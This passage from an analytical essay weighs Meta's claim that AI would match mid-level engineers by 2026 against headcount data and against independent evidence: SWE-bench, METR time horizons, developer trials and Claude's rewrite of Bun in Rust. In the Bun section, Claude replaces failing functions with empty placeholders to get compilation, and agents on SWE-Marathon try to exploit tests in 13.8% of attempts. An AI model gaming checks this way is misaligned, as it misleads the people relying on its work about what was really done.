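The cancelled November wave is harder to interpret. The Next Web's article first says that Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not deliver, but later acknowledges that Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. He was also under pressure from employees, who were in open revolt by 19 May, and from some investors, who were asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. In a half-yearly staff survey, favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%. Disappointing data on agents may have contributed too, although Bosworth's post comparing the growth in code with the growth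 in features dates from June, after the decision.

The smaller teams' struggles don't clearly show whether the agents could do a mid-level engineer's job either. Orosz reports that some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and had trouble with their workloads, and an AI able to do that job should have made up some of the loss. But some teams had lost the people who knew their systems best, and even a capable human replacement would have needed months to catch up.

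A year and a half after the Rogan interview, Zuckerberg told the meeting that he expected more significant benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. This is consistent with what he told investors in January 2025 about a more dramatic change in "'26 and beyond", but it makes it hard to argue that AI had reduced Meta's need for engineers in 2025.

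### A smaller company, and some reversals

Meta's workforce shrank in 2026. The company had 77,986 employees at the end of March (Meta, 2026) and reported 75,472 at the end of June. The June figure still included about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs, most of whom were due to drop out of the count by the end of September. Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than at the end of 2025.

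The layoffs account for only part of the decline. Headcount fell by about 3,400 in the first half of the year, even with those 8,000 people still counted. Resignations and unfilled vacancies could explain much of that, and Project OT also called for pushing out people Meta considered poor performers.

Meta has since softened parts of the reorganisation. It let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams, according to Politis. By September it was asking some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to lead teams again (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*). In that division at least, the agents and remaining staff apparently could not make up for all the managers that executives had removed.

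Zuckerberg had told staff in May that he did not expect further company-wide layoffs in 2026. His statement covered neither smaller cuts nor 2027. In November, Meta was preparing a voluntary departure plan for about 100 employees in France, a third of its jobs there, according to *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France* (Erculisse, 2026). In an essay on the future of AI, Zuckerberg has predicted plenty of jobs across the economy while allowing that "company sizes may shrink".

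## Checking the claim against independent tests of AI programmers

Any company's AI would count under the loose form of the capability reading, as long as it existed by the end of 2025. Researchers outside Meta have tested the leading models on real bug reports, on tasks of increasing length, and with working developers using them, but each test covers only part of a mid-level engineer's job.

### Fixing real bugs

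During 2025 the standard test of AI programmers was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and has to produce a code change. Hidden tests then run on the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. Others pass on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for the problem only if every test passes.

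Three months before the Rogan interview, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, solved 49% of the problems. According to OpenAI, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, so the leading model in December 2025 was solving about 75% to 81% of them.

Many of these problems are easier than a mid-level engineer's normal work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) criticised the benchmark for concentrating on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. About a third of the problems (161 of 500) need changes to only one or two lines. The benchmark also does not test designing a feature, writing its specification or agreeing the details with other teams.

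OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 because it had found two faults that distort the results in opposite directions. One was that some tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function name that the description never mentioned. Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%.

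The other fault, contamination, raises scores. Because the projects are public, their bug fixes can end up in a model's training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required, apparently from the project's release notes in its training data. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that an AI would fix 80% of the bugs in a company's private code.

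*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for both the easy problems and the contamination. The reference solutions to its 1,865 problems average 107 lines across four files. A professional might need hours or days to solve one, which is much closer to the work of an E4, Meta's mid-level grade. Some of the problems come from private code that the researchers bought from startups, and this code is unlikely to be in the models' training data.

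Scores were much lower, with the best models available in September 2025 solving 43.6% of the public problems (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 17.8% of those from the startups' code (Claude Opus 4.1). Models tested on both sets did far worse on the startups' code. GPT-5 fell from 41.8% to 15.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.7% to 9.1%. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the startups' code may also have been harder to work with.

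These results probably understate what AI could do by December. The researchers limited each model to 50 steps in a basic general-purpose agent, and stronger models came out in November and December. However, people had made the tasks easier by rewriting each one to remove ambiguity and listing the requirements, including function names where necessary. An E4 is expected to work out much of that alone. No Meta model was among the top scorers, which counts against the strict form of the capability reading.

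### How long a task AI could finish

METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, so it is a measure of difficulty, and the AI itself may finish much sooner. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, runs each model several times on every task, and fits a curve to the results:

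$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter than $h$.

METR's estimates for some leading models are:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
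|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about tenfold in a year. By the end of 2025, the best models had an even chance of completing a well-defined task that would take a person most of a working day.

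But an even chance of success is a weak standard for an employee. An engineer who failed at half of their day-long tasks would need a lot of supervision, because a colleague would have to check all their work and redo much of it. Running the AI again doesn't always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

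At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2 could handle tasks of just under an hour. An E4 delivers whole features, which usually take days. If the fitted curve also holds at higher reliability, GPT-5.2 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about six minutes, though METR has too few suitable tasks to measure such high rates well. However, the professionals also failed some of the tasks, and METR uses only the times of those who succeeded.

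The estimates are also very uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave a range for Claude Opus 4.5 of 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower GPT-5.2's to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, but could as much as double the 80% horizons. In the most favourable case, December's best model would have been 80% reliable on tasks of nearly two hours.

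Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. The growth in the 50% horizon during 2025 was all above 30 minutes, so it reflects a large gain in ability. The 80% horizon grew from 6 to 55 minutes, and much of that growth was below 30 minutes, where it may have been easier to achieve.

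METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes an engineer's job difficult. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this makes many of them so unrealistic that people can read too much into even the 80% figures. METR says a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years would be faster, so a horizon of six and a half hours covers work that would take that engineer less time.

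### AI in the hands of experienced developers

The best-known experiment on real programming work is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

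The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%. With so few developers, the size of the effect is uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2025) considered it a much more robust finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That is a good reason to discount impressions of AI's productivity, including those of executives.

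The trial is weaker evidence on whether AI matched a mid-level engineer, because it measured how much AI helped experts. Someone who has worked on a project for five years may well take longer to explain a two-hour task to a capable new colleague and check the result than to do the task themselves. An AI as good as a mid-level engineer could slow an expert down for the same reason.

The timing is a larger limitation. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the newest model most participants used had a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with more than five hours for the best models in December. The software around the models had changed too. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement between April and December came from agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that many people saw the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and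 a major Claude Code update as a "step-change". The trial shows that AI fell short of its reputation in the first half of the year, but provides little evidence about whether it met Zuckerberg's deadline.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to test newer AI tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part in the original trial, AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the range again included a slowdown.

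METR doesn't trust these estimates. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. The developers' reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful, although the first trial showed that developers can be very wrong about how much AI helps them.

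### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

METR also checked whether the people who run the projects would accept AI-written code that passed the benchmark. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, according to The Decoder. LeadDev reports that the researchers mixed in known human-written changes for comparison. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

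If that rate applied to the 80.9% score, maintainers would accept the first attempt at only about 40% of the benchmark's problems. This figure is rough because the agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025, and three projects may not represent all 12. METR also warns against treating the rejections as a fundamental limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their code after a review, as human engineers routinely do.

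An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), helps to explain the rejections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of real tasks, but researchers also examined its code for faults that such tests don't catch, including missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that was hard to read or maintain. Any one of these could stop a project from accepting the change.

AI can therefore score well on benchmarks and still produce disappointing results on real work. A benchmark shows whether code does what the tests check. Maintainers also have to work with that code for years, and the trial tested whether AI saved time for people who already knew the project well. An E4 engineer has to write code that meets the maintainers' standard and review other people's code against it.

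AI agents did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025. It tested agents on complete freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5%. But many of the projects were in fields such as product design, architecture and video animation, so the figure is a poor measure of programming ability.

### Rewriting Bun in 2026

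By spring 2026, agents were doing programming work on a scale that none of the 2025 tests had covered. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026, supervised by one engineer. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

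Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first full draft didn't run. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun's existing test suite passed on every platform.

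The agents still needed supervision. Early on, some used commands that disrupted the others' work. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. In both cases Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. The rewrite fixed 128 bugs in the old version and introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in an installed copy.

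Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At the US pay Ahmad gives for an E4, they would have cost $600,000 to $900,000. The AI cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, plus Sumner's own time. In January 2025 Zuckerberg expected an AI engineer to be very expensive at first, but on this project the AI was already much cheaper than people.

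However, translating a program is an unusually suitable job for agents. The old program defined what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could show where the two differed. Much of the work could also be divided by file. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so by that standard the port was shorter than its size suggests, although making the translated files work together was much harder to divide. The agents did not have to decide what users needed or work out what a vague request meant, as an E4 often does.

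Results on other long projects were weaker. *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 very long tasks in software and related fields, found in June 2026 that the leading coding agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the test or its environment instead of doing the work as intended.

The port can't show that a mid-level AI engineer existed in December 2025, because Sumner used a model that Anthropic still hadn't released in May. But it suggests that if Zuckerberg's deadline was too early, it was off by months rather than many years. METR's estimates suggest the same. The best 80% time horizon rose from 55 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December to 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. If a mid-level engineer should be able to complete half a day's well-defined work four times out of five, the best AI was well short of that standard in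 December 2025 but close to it in April 2026.
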